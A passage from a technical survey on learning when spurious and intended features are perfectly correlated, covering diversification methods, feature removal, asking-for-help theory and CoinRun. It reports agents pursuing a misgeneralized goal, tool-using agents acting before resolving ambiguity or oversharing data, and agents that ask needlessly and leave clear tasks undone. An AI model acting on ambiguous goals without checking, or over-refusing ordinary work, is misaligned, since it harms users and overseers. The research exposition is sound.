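If no photograph shows a cow on sand, a computer might be able to generate one. For a two-dimensional demonstration, Pagliardini and colleagues generated D-BAT's unlabeled points by adversarial perturbation, which alters existing inputs to change a model's output. Images require a more elaborate method, such as a *diffusion model*. It learns to remove noise from pictures, then creates a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. But if every cow in its training pictures stands on grass, it is unclear why the model would draw one on sand.

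Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, found that a diffusion model can produce new combinations of features if its training stops at the right time. They trained diffusion models on three sets of images with completely correlated features. On colored shapes, they counted new combinations with a nearly perfect classifier trained on the full dataset. Early in training, the diffusion model produced many new combinations, but the pictures did not yet resemble the data. Later, the pictures were realistic and some still combined features in new ways. With further training, the model reproduced the training data almost perfectly and new combinations became rare. A more accurate generator is therefore a worse substitute for the missing data, because an exact copy of the source distribution has a mix rate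 of zero.

The researchers then trained 100 classifiers on each dataset and made them disagree on 3,000 generated images. They tried five disagreement losses, including one based on mutual information like the one in DivDis. For comparison, they repeated the training with real images in which the features were uncorrelated. Without any disagreement loss, all 100 classifiers relied on the same shortcut. The table shows how many stopped relying on it.

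| Dataset and shortcut | Real images, best loss | Generated images, best loss | Real images, mutual information | Generated images, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes: color | 16% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Faces: ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Celebrity faces: pale skin | 14% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

With the best loss for each dataset, generated images had about two thirds of the effect of real ones. Scimeca and colleagues say their method is sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts, but in every test with generated images, at least 77% of the classifiers still relied on the shortcut. A two-stage method needs only one good hypothesis, so even 9 classifiers in 100 that avoid the shortcut could be enough if they were accurate.

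The classifiers may have given up the shortcut without learning much in its place. A classifier counted as having abandoned the shortcut if its accuracy was highest on a test of some other feature, however low that accuracy was. The classifiers also became worse at their original task. On celebrity faces, average accuracy on held-out source data fell from 85.7% to 65.0% with the loss that changed the most classifiers. Many of them were therefore no longer consistent with the training data.

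The experiments also used real images with uncorrelated features to set the weight of the disagreement loss. This would be impossible for someone who needs generated images because no such real images exist. To decide when to stop training the generator, the researchers suggest watching the classifiers instead, and stopping when their answers become most diverse with the least loss of accuracy.

None of this contradicts the two-world argument. A generator trained only on the source photographs is part of the learning algorithm, and its pictures would be the same whether the designers meant the label to refer to the animal or the background. It can draw a cow on sand, but the information that decides between the two comes from a person labeling the drawing "cow". Generated images could therefore be useful for asking a person to label them, provided that the person can recognize what they show,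 which might be hard if a half-trained generator draws something that is part cow and part camel.

An image generator trained on a much larger collection of photographs could draw a cow on sand from a written prompt. But an engineer who knew to ask for that would already have thought of the background as a possible problem.

### Gradient diversity

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) trains models to differ without additional images. It compares the models' *input gradients*, which measure how much each model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A model that relies on the background has a large gradient for the background and almost none for the animal. These gradients can be computed at every training image, so the models can be compared even where they all give the same answer.

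For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$ at an input *h*, which is usually a list of features from a pretrained network, the similarity is the dot product

$$\delta(h) = \nabla_h g_1^\star(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2^\star(h),$$

where the star denotes the score of the highest-scoring label. Training minimizes the source loss plus λ times the sum of these similarities, over all pairs of models and all training images.

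A simple case shows why this can work. Let *c* be +1 for a camel and −1 for a cow, and let *s* be +1 for sand and −1 for grass. A classifier computes the score *ac* + *bs* and answers "camel" when it is positive. In the source data *c* = *s*, so every classifier with *a* + *b* = 1 has the same scores and the same source loss. The background classifier has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Its gradient is (0, 1), so its similarity to any other classifier is that classifier's *b*. A copy of the background classifier has a similarity of 1, an even mixture has 0.5, and the animal classifier has 0. Minimizing the similarity lowers *b*, and once *b* is below 0.5 the classifier labels a cow on sand correctly, even without any photographs of cows on sand to learn from.

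The example works because the input has only one number for the animal and one for the background. In a real photograph, one model could respond to the texture of the sand and another to the brightness of the sky. Their gradients would not overlap, but neither model would have learned anything about the animal. The number of models also matters. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that one model may mix robust and spurious features if there are too few models, and that each may learn only part of the intended feature if there are too many.

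They tested the method on the grids of four images that Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis, in which each block predicts the label perfectly in training. Ordinary networks relied entirely on the handwritten digit and did no better than chance on the other three blocks, even when they trained 32 networks. With 96 models and the gradient penalty, the best model for each block reached 95.8% accuracy on digits, 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on small photographs, compared with 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% for a network of the same type when only that block was predictive. The method therefore found all four features even though they never separated in the source data.

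Lee and colleagues had much less success with the gradient penalty. In their implementation on Waterbirds-CC, two models trained with it had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, slightly below the 34.8% of an ordinary ensemble and far below the 82.4% of DivDis. The comparison favored DivDis, because the gradient penalty's designers recommend more than 64 models and DivDis also had unlabeled images with a favorable mix rate. But another experiment suggests that the number of models was not the only problem. With 16 models, Lee and colleagues reproduced the good results on the four-block images. When they doubled the width and height of those images, accuracy on every block except the digits fell to about 50%, which is chance. They suspect that methods based on input gradients are sensitive to the number of inputs.

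Using a pretrained network can impose another limit. Pagliardini and colleagues note that classifiers on top of such a network can use only the features it has kept. If simplicity bias caused the network to discard a feature during pretraining, no penalty on the classifiers can recover it.

Even when the method finds the right feature, someone still has to identify the model that uses it. Teney and colleagues say that generalizing to a new distribution requires information beyond the source data, and that their method postpones the need for this information until a model is chosen. In one of their tests, a classifier is trained on photographs of activities in typical places, such as people climbing rocks, and has to recognize the same activities elsewhere, such as people climbing ice. They note that the same photographs and labels could equally well be used to train a classifier of places.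 Their best model reached 67.1% accuracy on this test, compared with 64.9% without the penalty, but they selected it by its accuracy on the test data.

Without conflicting examples, an engineer could not select a model that way or use active querying, since the models give the same answer on every available photograph. The remaining option is to inspect the models, for example with Grad-CAM. On the four-block images, a map of the gradients clearly shows which block each model uses.

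### Removing features by inspection

A person can also inspect a single classifier and remove the parts that respond to spurious features, instead of training a diverse set of classifiers and choosing one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) describes one such method, SHIFT, and demonstrates it on a classifier that tells professors from nurses using short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training data, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so gender and profession are perfectly correlated.

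The classifier is a small addition to a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. SHIFT uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down the language model's internal activity into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The method has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the correlated biographies.
2. Find the features that have the greatest causal effect on its output.
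3. Have a person look at examples of text that activate each feature, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
4. Switch off the irrelevant features. In one variant, the classifier then trains again on those that remain.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* shows some features that respond to words about medicine or academia and others that detect the word "he" or women's names. A person can sort these without reading any biographies of male nurses. The two-world argument does not apply, because someone who wanted a gender classifier would have kept the features for names and removed those for medicine.

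The language model's individual neurons are much harder to judge this way. The researchers could not tell from the examples whether a given neuron contributed more to gender or to profession. For comparison with SHIFT, they therefore gave the neuron-based version an advantage by choosing the neurons to remove using a balanced set that included male nurses and female professors.

Later researchers have used such balanced sets more widely, so their results are less informative about cases where conflicting examples are missing. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies SHIFT with specialized sparse autoencoders and, for comparison, with a general-purpose one. The general-purpose version reached 88.5% accuracy on profession, 54.0% on gender (where 50% would mean no trace of gender remained) and 76.0% on the worst group. The researchers chose which features to remove without a person judging them.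 They ranked the features by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set, tried removing between 1 and 200, and kept the number that gave the best accuracy on profession. This shows that the features can be separated inside the model, but not that a person could find the right ones unaided.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) also automates the judgment, in order to compare sparse autoencoders with one another. The score is

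$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the three accuracies belong to the classifier after the removal, the classifier before it, and an "oracle" that serves as the upper limit. If these were 84%, 60% and 90%, the score would be 0.8, meaning that the removal had closed 80% of the gap. The accuracies come from balanced data, so an engineer who had only correlated biographies could not calculate the score and would not know when enough features were gone.

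More recent work still relies on human judgment. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ranks features by their influence on a simple classifier, and the researchers then use test prompts to identify the gender-related ones by hand. In tests on three language models, they compare the result with SHIFT and with a classifier trained on balanced data. They call the balanced classifier an upper bound and not a fair comparison, because it uses information the other methods lack.

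People's judgments of features can mislead, as they did in tests of *FIND* (2020), an earlier system for correcting text classifiers. Paid volunteers looked at word clouds for 30 features of a classifier that detects abusive language, and the researchers disabled an average of 12 based on their answers. This unexpectedly increased the classifier's gender bias on both datasets. The volunteers had been asked about the intended feature, abuse, and they considered many features relevant that responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned a gender. To reduce the bias, the researchers had to ask about the spurious feature, gender, instead. One annotator was told to disable every feature that involved gender words, even if it also detected abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features and reduced the bias on nearly all measures.

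The same paper found features for biographies that responded to phrases like "she supervises nursing students", in which gender and profession are impossible to separate. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to produce cleaner features, but it can do so only if the language model represents gender and profession separately. The model cannot have learned to do this from biographies in which the two are correlated, so it must have learned it in pretraining, from text about male nurses and female professors. Although SHIFT appears to work without conflicting examples, the pretraining data probably contained them.

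### Ablation and instructions during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed removing unwanted concepts while a language model trains on new data, instead of afterward. In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, researchers first look for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to an unwanted concept. If *v* is such a direction, with length 1, they replace the activity *h* at each training step with

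$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which removes everything that lies along *v*. Training then cannot reduce the loss by relying on that direction. With the biographies, it would have to make use of something other than gender.

By this formula, removing one concept also removes part of any concept that overlaps with it. If the cosine between the gender and profession directions is 0.6, removing gender leaves the profession direction at √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 of its original length, so the classifier keeps most of the intended signal. At a cosine of 0.95, only about 0.31 of the length would remain. The method is therefore least effective for concepts that the model has rarely encountered apart.

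*Inoculation prompting*, also introduced in 2025, instead adds a written instruction to each training example, telling the model to show the unwanted behavior. The finished model runs without that instruction. For the biographies, the instruction might be to judge by the pronouns. The language model could then give the right labels by following the instruction, so training would put less pressure on it to change how it responds when the instruction is absent.

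Training a model with an instruction to use the spurious feature makes sense when the aim is to keep it from picking up a bad habit. The method is less useful for teaching a concept when the spurious and intended features are completely correlated. If pronouns predict every label, a model told to judge by pronouns will make hardly any errors from which it could learn about professions. Its answers in use would then depend mostly on what it knew before this training. If the model already understands the words involved, asking it directly to classify people by profession and ignore their gender might work just as well.

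### Where the deciding information comes from

The table compares what each substitute relies on when the source data are completely correlated.

| Substitute | What separates the features | What shows which was meant | Who must know the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data from another domain | The design of the set | Labels or inspection | Whoever builds the set |
| Natural data from another domain | Differences between places, such as hospitals | Labels or inspection | Nobody in advance |
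| Hard source examples | Nothing, as there are no exceptions | Nothing | Knowing it would not help |
| Generated images | New combinations from an imperfect generator | A person's labels for the images | Nobody in advance |
| Gradient diversity | Sensitivity to different parts of the input | Inspection of each model | The person who chooses, on seeing it |
| Feature removal | Pretraining data | A person's judgment of each feature | The person who judges, on seeing it |
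| Concept ablation | Pretraining data | The choice of what to remove | The engineer, before training ends |
| Instructions in language | Pretraining data | The wording | The engineer who writes a warning against it |

An engineer may recognize a spurious feature on sight without having thought to name it in advance. Few people would list "bubbles in the microscope slide" as a danger before training an insect classifier, but many would see the problem at once if a tool showed them that the classifier responded to bubbles. Gradient maps and feature removal require only this recognition, so they can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. A written warning about bubbles could come only from someone who had already thought of them. An instruction to identify the insect by its body is easier to write, but it helps only if the model already has a separate concept of the body.

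Relying on people to recognize spurious features also has limits. The volunteers in *FIND* saw the features and still made the bias worse. People can also judge only the features the tool displays, so a spurious feature that the sparse autoencoder fails to isolate would stay in the classifier unnoticed.

Most substitutes also require that the features have already separated somewhere. Another hospital may use different equipment, and a language model's training data probably includes text about male nurses. But the signs of death had not separated anywhere before modern medicine. A person could still have imagined a patient who lived on after the heart had stopped, and decided what to call that condition, but someone would have had to think of the question first.

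## When the separating data arrives only after deployment

Suppose the engineers find no adequate substitute and deploy the classifier while the features are still completely correlated. A ranch uses it to sort animals. A drone photographs each animal where it stands, and a farmhand leads it to the pen that the classifier names. For weeks every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Then a cow wanders onto a sandy track, and the system must either name a pen or ask the farmhand what the animal is. If it asks, the farmhand's answer labels the photograph. As such cases accumulate, the engineers can run DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on the collected photographs and choose a classifier that relies on the animal rather than the background.

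This plan works only if the system flags the cow photograph for clarification. A single classifier that relies on the background would confidently output "camel." A second hypothesis with a different answer would reveal the conflict, but diversification learns that hypothesis from examples like this one, so the system needs such examples before it can recognize one. An ordinary ensemble doesn't help if every member has learned to rely on the background, because they will all output "camel" and the photograph will be recorded that way.

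A weak substitute for the missing data may still be useful here. A head trained on generated images might classify animals poorly, but the farmhand supplies the right answer, so to work as an alarm the head only has to disagree with the first classifier on conflicting examples and agree with it on nearly everything else.

### How long the wait is

Let *r* be the mix rate in deployment. If the inputs are independent, the first conflicting example arrives after 1/*r* inputs on average. The chance of having seen none after *N* inputs is (1 − *r*)^*N*, which falls to 5% at about *N* = 3/*r*. At *r* = 0.0001, a drone that takes 1,000 photographs a day would need 10,000 photographs, or ten days, on average to see its first conflicting example, and about 30,000 photographs, or a month, to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

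One conflicting example may not be enough for diversification. D-BAT's theorem requires both cows on sand and camels on grass. If the two are equally common, the first kind appears after 1/*r* inputs on average and the other after another 2/*r*, so seeing both also takes an average of 30,000 photographs.

If the engineers wait longer, they will collect more conflicting examples, but the share will stay at 0.0001, far below 0.1, the lowest rate that Daniels and colleagues tested. With batches of 64, as in their image experiments, only about one batch in 156 would contain a conflicting example. The engineers would have to filter the collection first.

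A person could check 1% of the photographs at random. On average, they would see the first conflicting example after a million photographs, when the system had already mishandled about 99 others. An anomaly detector, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data, might do better. If it caught 90% of the conflicting examples and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then out of a million photographs it would flag 90 of the 100 conflicting ones and about 10,000 others. This would raise the mix rate among the flagged photographs to 0.9%. To reach 10%, the detector's false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.08%. Daniels and colleagues suggest that such detectors could help set ACE's bound, but warn that the detectors would have to ignore inputs that look new although the features still agree. For example, a new camera could set off an alarm for every photograph.

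### What a mistake costs

Let *a* be the cost of asking a question, *w* the cost of a wrong action, and *p* the probability that the action is wrong. Considering only the current input, asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,w > a.$$

A system that recognizes a conflict and considers both concepts equally likely has *p* = 0.5, so it should ask whenever a mistake is more than twice as bad as asking a question. A system that can't tell conflicting inputs from ordinary ones has *p* = *r*/2, or 0.00005 in the example. It should ask only if a mistake is more than 20,000 times as bad as asking, and then it should ask about every photograph. Recognizing the conflict therefore matters more than exactly how burdensome a question is.

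Putting a cow in the camel pen is a reversible mistake. The farmhand moves the cow and reports the error, which gives the engineers the same label that a question would have. The mistake causes more trouble than a question, but the report helps prevent later mistakes. If nobody reports the error, the system repeats it about 100 times in every million photographs.

Now suppose the drone gives each animal it classifies as a camel an injection that is harmless to camels and fatal to cows. The first death can't be undone, but it could supply a label that protects other cows. In the worst cases, a single mistake ends the operation, so the label comes too late to help. If each input in such a case has probability *r* of being a conflicting example, a system that mishandles all of them survives *T* inputs with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*. At *r* = 0.0001, this is 37% after 10,000 inputs and 5% after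 30,000.

Some recent tests of AI agents reflect this difference. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a scoring scheme for tasks with ambiguous goals. The scheme gives the largest weight, 40%, to making no changes before the ambiguity is resolved, and 25% to asking a person or safely deferring. Another 20% is for keeping any investigation read-only and within the assigned limits, so an agent can earn credit for investigating before it asks.

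### Asking only when hypotheses disagree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) works out how many labels a learner must ask for if it may never make a mistake. In the paper's framework, KWIK, which is the one from MIRI's talk, the learner may ask for a label instead of answering. An opponent picks the correct hypothesis from a known set *H* and then chooses the inputs one at a time. When labels are exact, a single wrong answer counts as failure.

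If *H* is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple procedure never fails:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits all the labels so far.
2. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer for the new input, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, ask for the label and discard every hypothesis that got it wrong.

The correct hypothesis is in the set from the start and no label ever contradicts it, so it always remains. When all the remaining hypotheses agree, they therefore agree on the right answer. The learner asks only when at least two of them disagree, and the label must then eliminate at least one. Since the correct one is never eliminated, the number of questions is at most

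$$|H| - 1.$$

If *H* contains only the animal classifier and the background classifier, the learner makes at most one query. It makes this query at the first photograph on which the two classifiers disagree, which arrives after 10,000 photographs on average. The learner makes no mistakes before the query, because the classifiers agree on every earlier photograph, and none after it.

Li and colleagues give a larger example about a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 10 patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner needs at most 89 questions to predict whether a fight will break out in each of the 1,024 possible groups.

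No smaller bound holds for every set of the same size. Suppose one hypothesis labels every input 0, and each of *n* others labels a different single input 1. If the all-zero hypothesis is correct, the learner has to ask about each of those *n* inputs, and each answer eliminates only one alternative. A learner that guessed 0 every time would make at most one mistake whichever hypothesis was correct. For rules that require several of *n* yes-or-no conditions to hold at once, Li and colleagues note that a guessing learner makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. When mistakes do little harm and someone reports them, guessing can be much better.

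A neural network doesn't satisfy the assumptions behind the bound. It can represent so many functions that |*H*| − 1 is too large to be a practical limit. If the learner kept every function that fits the source labels, at least two would disagree on each new photograph, so it would have to ask every time, even about an ordinary cow on grass. Training avoids this by returning a single function, but then there is no disagreement to trigger a question.

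Using a few diversified heads is a compromise that gives a computer a small enough set to compare. But the guarantee requires one of them to be correct on every input. If neither head follows the animal, both may agree on a wrong answer, and the system won't ask for a label. Li and colleagues left the case where the correct hypothesis is outside the set as an open problem. If the farmhand is wrong 10% of the time, one answer also has a 10% chance of eliminating the correct head. Taking the majority of three independent answers reduces this to 2.8%, but if the answers must be about different animals, the average wait triples to 30,000 photographs.

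### Guarantees when mistakes are final

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between inputs. The learner can ask a mentor, who shows what he would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's score is the product of these probabilities over all steps. If each action is 99.99% safe, a run of 10,000 actions has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

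They first prove a negative result. Even if the mentor always avoids catastrophe, any algorithm whose rate of questions falls to zero is nearly certain to cause one in the worst case. They then prove that both the rate of questions and the learner's total shortfall relative to the mentor can approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are recoverable. This also requires *local generalization*: what the mentor does for one input must be nearly as good for a similar one. Formally,

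$$\big|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where π is the mentor's policy, μ(*x*, *y*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *y* on input *x*, and *L* is a constant.

Suppose we measure similarity with a network that has learned only the background. A cow on sand and a camel on sand then have nearly the same representation, so the right-hand side is close to zero. But the mentor's action for the camel, the injection, would kill the cow, so the left-hand side is large and the assumption fails. The assumption could hold if the representation separated the animals, but training on data where animal and background are completely correlated does not require the network to separate them.

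*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to actions that change which situations come next. Its example of the difficulty is a choice between two actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner without help can't tell which is which and can't safely try either. Some earlier definitions of success compare the learner only with what is still achievable after its own mistakes. By that standard, a learner that has chosen the bad action is performing perfectly, because no later action can increase its reward.

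Their algorithm's average shortfall per step approaches zero, and so does its rate of questions. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions *n* needed to describe a situation grows. The bound on the total shortfall over *T* steps grows with exponent (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), so the bound on the average shrinks like

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

A tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and 10²² times as many with ten. Useful descriptions of photographs usually have hundreds of dimensions. Real inputs may be much easier than the worst case, but the theorem alone gives little reassurance about a drone.

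### CoinRun

Researchers use CoinRun, a simple video game, to study the same problem in agents. The player starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

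A small amount of randomization during training can prevent the error. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Both remedies add conflicting examples and their rewards to the training data, which is impossible if the coin first moves after deployment.

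Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claim in *CoinRun* that an ACE agent solves the problem without new reward information. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right, then explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right. It saved images from the first 50 time steps of each new level, up to 2,500 steps in all. ACE compared these unlabeled images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward hypotheses, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained on the new levels for another 100,000 time steps, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

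The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 further levels:

| Agent | Experience of levels with moved coins | Human choice | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements to the right | No | No | 55.50% |
| Standard training | No | No | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | Yes | No | 65.42% |
| ACE, chosen hypothesis | Yes | Yes | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Standard training adds less than four points, which the researchers attribute to avoiding obstacles. The ACE agent's gain probably comes from a better goal rather than extra practice, since its additional 100,000 steps are only 0.05% of the 200 million in standard training. In one level, it also turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

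"Solves" is too strong, though, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without a score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, it is hard to tell how many of these failures come from a wrong goal rather than difficult levels. The claim about reward information is accurate for the game, which supplied no new rewards, but a person's choice between two reward hypotheses is also information about the reward.

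More importantly for deployment, the agent had plenty of unlabeled experience in which the features separated. The coin had moved throughout the new levels, so 50 levels were enough. If it had moved in only one level in 10,000, a sample of 50 would have had a 0.5% chance of including one. The agent also collected this experience by playing. Hitting a monster while exploring a game only ends the level, but a drone that explored by giving injections would kill cows before anyone saw the two hypotheses.

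### Acting on several hypotheses at once

The agent that maximized the average of both hypotheses did better than standard training without a human having to choose between them. An agent can often find actions that serve several goals, such as avoiding a monster on the way to either the coin or the wall. It could act on its own when an action is good under all its hypotheses and ask a human only when they conflict, just as a KWIK learner requests a label only when its hypotheses disagree.

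Averaging can break this rule. Suppose one plan is worth 10 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, while another is worth 5 and 4. The average favors the first plan, which is nearly worthless if the second hypothesis is right. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms instead. That gives 0 for the first plan and about 3 for the second, so the agent would choose the second, which is acceptable under both hypotheses. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that two extrapolations of a value can be exact opposites, in which case no compromise is possible. Armstrong agreed that the approach doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, but thought that an extrapolation should not reverse a value without some evidence for the reversal. In the case of the cow on sand, the two labels are opposed and the source data support both equally well. There is no intermediate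 pen, so the system has to ask or leave the animal where it is.

### Whether agents ask in time

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent would ask for help at the right moment. They trained one agent with the coin at the right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. On levels with randomly placed coins, the first agent could ask the expert for its next action. They tried five measures of the first agent's uncertainty about its own actions, using the training levels to set the thresholds for asking.

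All five improved the results, even when the agent asked rarely. But it usually asked after reaching the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training, and rarely when it passed the coin in the middle of a level. By then it had already made its mistake. It could still go back here, but asking that late would not have helped if the action had been irreversible.

The researchers then tried an anomaly detector. It did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures when it used the raw images and clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation, but in the latter case its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. Asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector that used the internal representation and significantly better than the uncertainty measures, probably because some of the random requests came early in the level.

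To find out how well an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The system given the raw images asked in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The system given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of time steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Both systems did far better than the other methods, but they had been trained on the conflicting examples, which a newly deployed agent lacks.

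The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, no rule based on that internal state could detect that the coin had moved, which is a more basic problem than a missing second hypothesis. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for the more realistic problem, where an agent has no contact with experts during training and must decide when to hand over control in changed conditions.

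### Language models and ambiguous goals

A language model has probably read about both cows and deserts, so it may recognize an ambiguity without having seen a conflicting example in its current task. Recent tests suggest that it often acts without asking even so. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave tool-using agents ambiguous tasks in which the right first step was to ask a question. In 38.8% of 495 runs, the agent made changes before asking. On clear tasks, agents ended with a question and left the task undone in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, depending on the model. The model with the highest rate also completed the fewest tasks, so a rule of always asking would leave more tasks unfinished. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore pairs each case where an agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act.

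An agent may also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 sessions each, with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. That may be early enough to correct a draft report, but it is too late if the agent has already sent a message. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gives an example in which an agent running on GPT-4.1 shared notes with someone the user barely knew and left the default setting of full access in place.

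These tests concern ambiguity in a request, which an agent can notice by reading carefully, but careful reading may not reveal an ambiguity in training data. *Ambig-DS* (2026) comes closer to the training-data case with data-science tasks that have both an intended target and a decoy. The agent may ask one question before it starts, and a simulated user answers only what the agent literally asks. An agent that has noticed both targets can ask which one is intended, but an agent that has noticed only the decoy might ask how to split the data, get a correct answer, and still predict the wrong target.

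## How continual learning changes the dependence

In *continual learning*, a system keeps training while it is in use, on data that arrive in sequence and whose distribution may change. The ranch's classifier might update every night on the day's photographs and any comments the farmhand has made about them.

Continual learning weakens the two-world argument, which assumed a fixed body of data in which the features never separate. Once the farmhand labels one cow on sand, the data depend on whether the designers meant the animal or the background. Later conflicts are also easier to find than the first, because a system with an animal head and a background head can flag every photograph on which they disagree. At 1,000 photographs a day and a mix rate of 0.0001, that is about 37 photographs a year.

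New data do not always contain new conflicts, though. In *Continual Feature Selection*, Lesort (2022) built a stream of ten stages in which a classifier had to tell means of transport (including horses) from other animals. Each training image carried a small square whose color indicated the class, and the two colors changed at every stage. The test images had no squares. After one stage, the classifier was nearly perfect on images with squares and close to chance on images without them. Later stages brought new colors, but a rule that assigned each color seen so far to its class would still have fitted every label, unless a color recurred with the other class.

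Lesort also tried *replay*, which stores some earlier examples (here 100 per class) and mixes them into later training. Replay worked when up to three quarters of the images had squares, but not when all did. Three of five methods designed to ignore features that vary between environments did better, but their average accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with 96.7% for training without squares. Starting from a network pretrained on other photographs removed the problem, although Lesort doubts this would work as easily for more complex spurious features. Similarly, if a ranch moved its cows from grass to snow and its camels from sand to gravel, its photographs would change a great deal without including a single conflicting example.

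### A drifting mix rate

Suppose a drought shrinks the pasture, so each month more cows stand on sand and more camels follow the remaining water onto grass. The table shows how the three losses score the correct pair of heads on 100 photographs from each month. The labels are balanced, the heads are fully confident, and ACE uses a bound of 0.2.

| Mix rate | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: penalized, of 100 | ACE: penalized, of 20 |
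|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.76 bits | 96 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 bits | 80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 bits | 20 | 0 |

DivDis suits only the third month. ACE accepts the correct pair from the second month on, but by the fourth its bound is so far below the true rate that many incorrect pairs score just as well. When the rain returns and the rate drops to 0.04, ACE trains the heads to disagree on 16 photographs where they should agree. Daniels and colleagues, like Benoit and colleagues, measured how much an unsuitable mix rate hurts performance by comparing fixed datasets, so any estimate of the accuracy a system would lose as the rate drifts during training is an inference from their results.

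The balance of labels can also drift, which may help or hurt DivDis. In the sentence-pair data that Daniels and colleagues used, nearly all the conflicting examples are contradictions without negation words. As the actual mix rate rises from 0.1 to 1, the mix rate at which the correct heads would have zero mutual information rises from 0.21 to 0.88. It stays within about 0.12 of the actual rate, so the first DivDis penalty would remain roughly suitable. But the share of contradictions rises from 16% to 94%, so if the expected share of labels were fixed in advance, the second penalty would push a correct head away from the right labels.

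The engineers also have to decide how far back the unlabeled set should reach, which determines the mix rate. If three dry months had a rate of 0.4 and the other nine months had no conflicting photographs, extending the set from the dry months to the whole year lowers the rate to 0.1. Once two heads separate animal from background well, the engineers can do better by drawing stored photographs on which the heads agree and disagree in whatever proportion suits their loss, though this controls the rate only for features that have already separated.

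### When three features separate one at a time

Suppose camels on the ranch wear halters and cows do not. The source photographs then contain three completely correlated features: the background (*a*), the animal's body (*b*), and the halter (*c*). The feature the designers intend is *b*.

| Photograph | *a*: sand | *b*: camel's body | *c*: halter | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, camel | yes | yes | yes | camel |
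| Source, cow | no | no | no | cow |
| Spring, camel on grass | no | yes | yes | camel |
| Autumn, cow with a halter | no | no | yes | cow |

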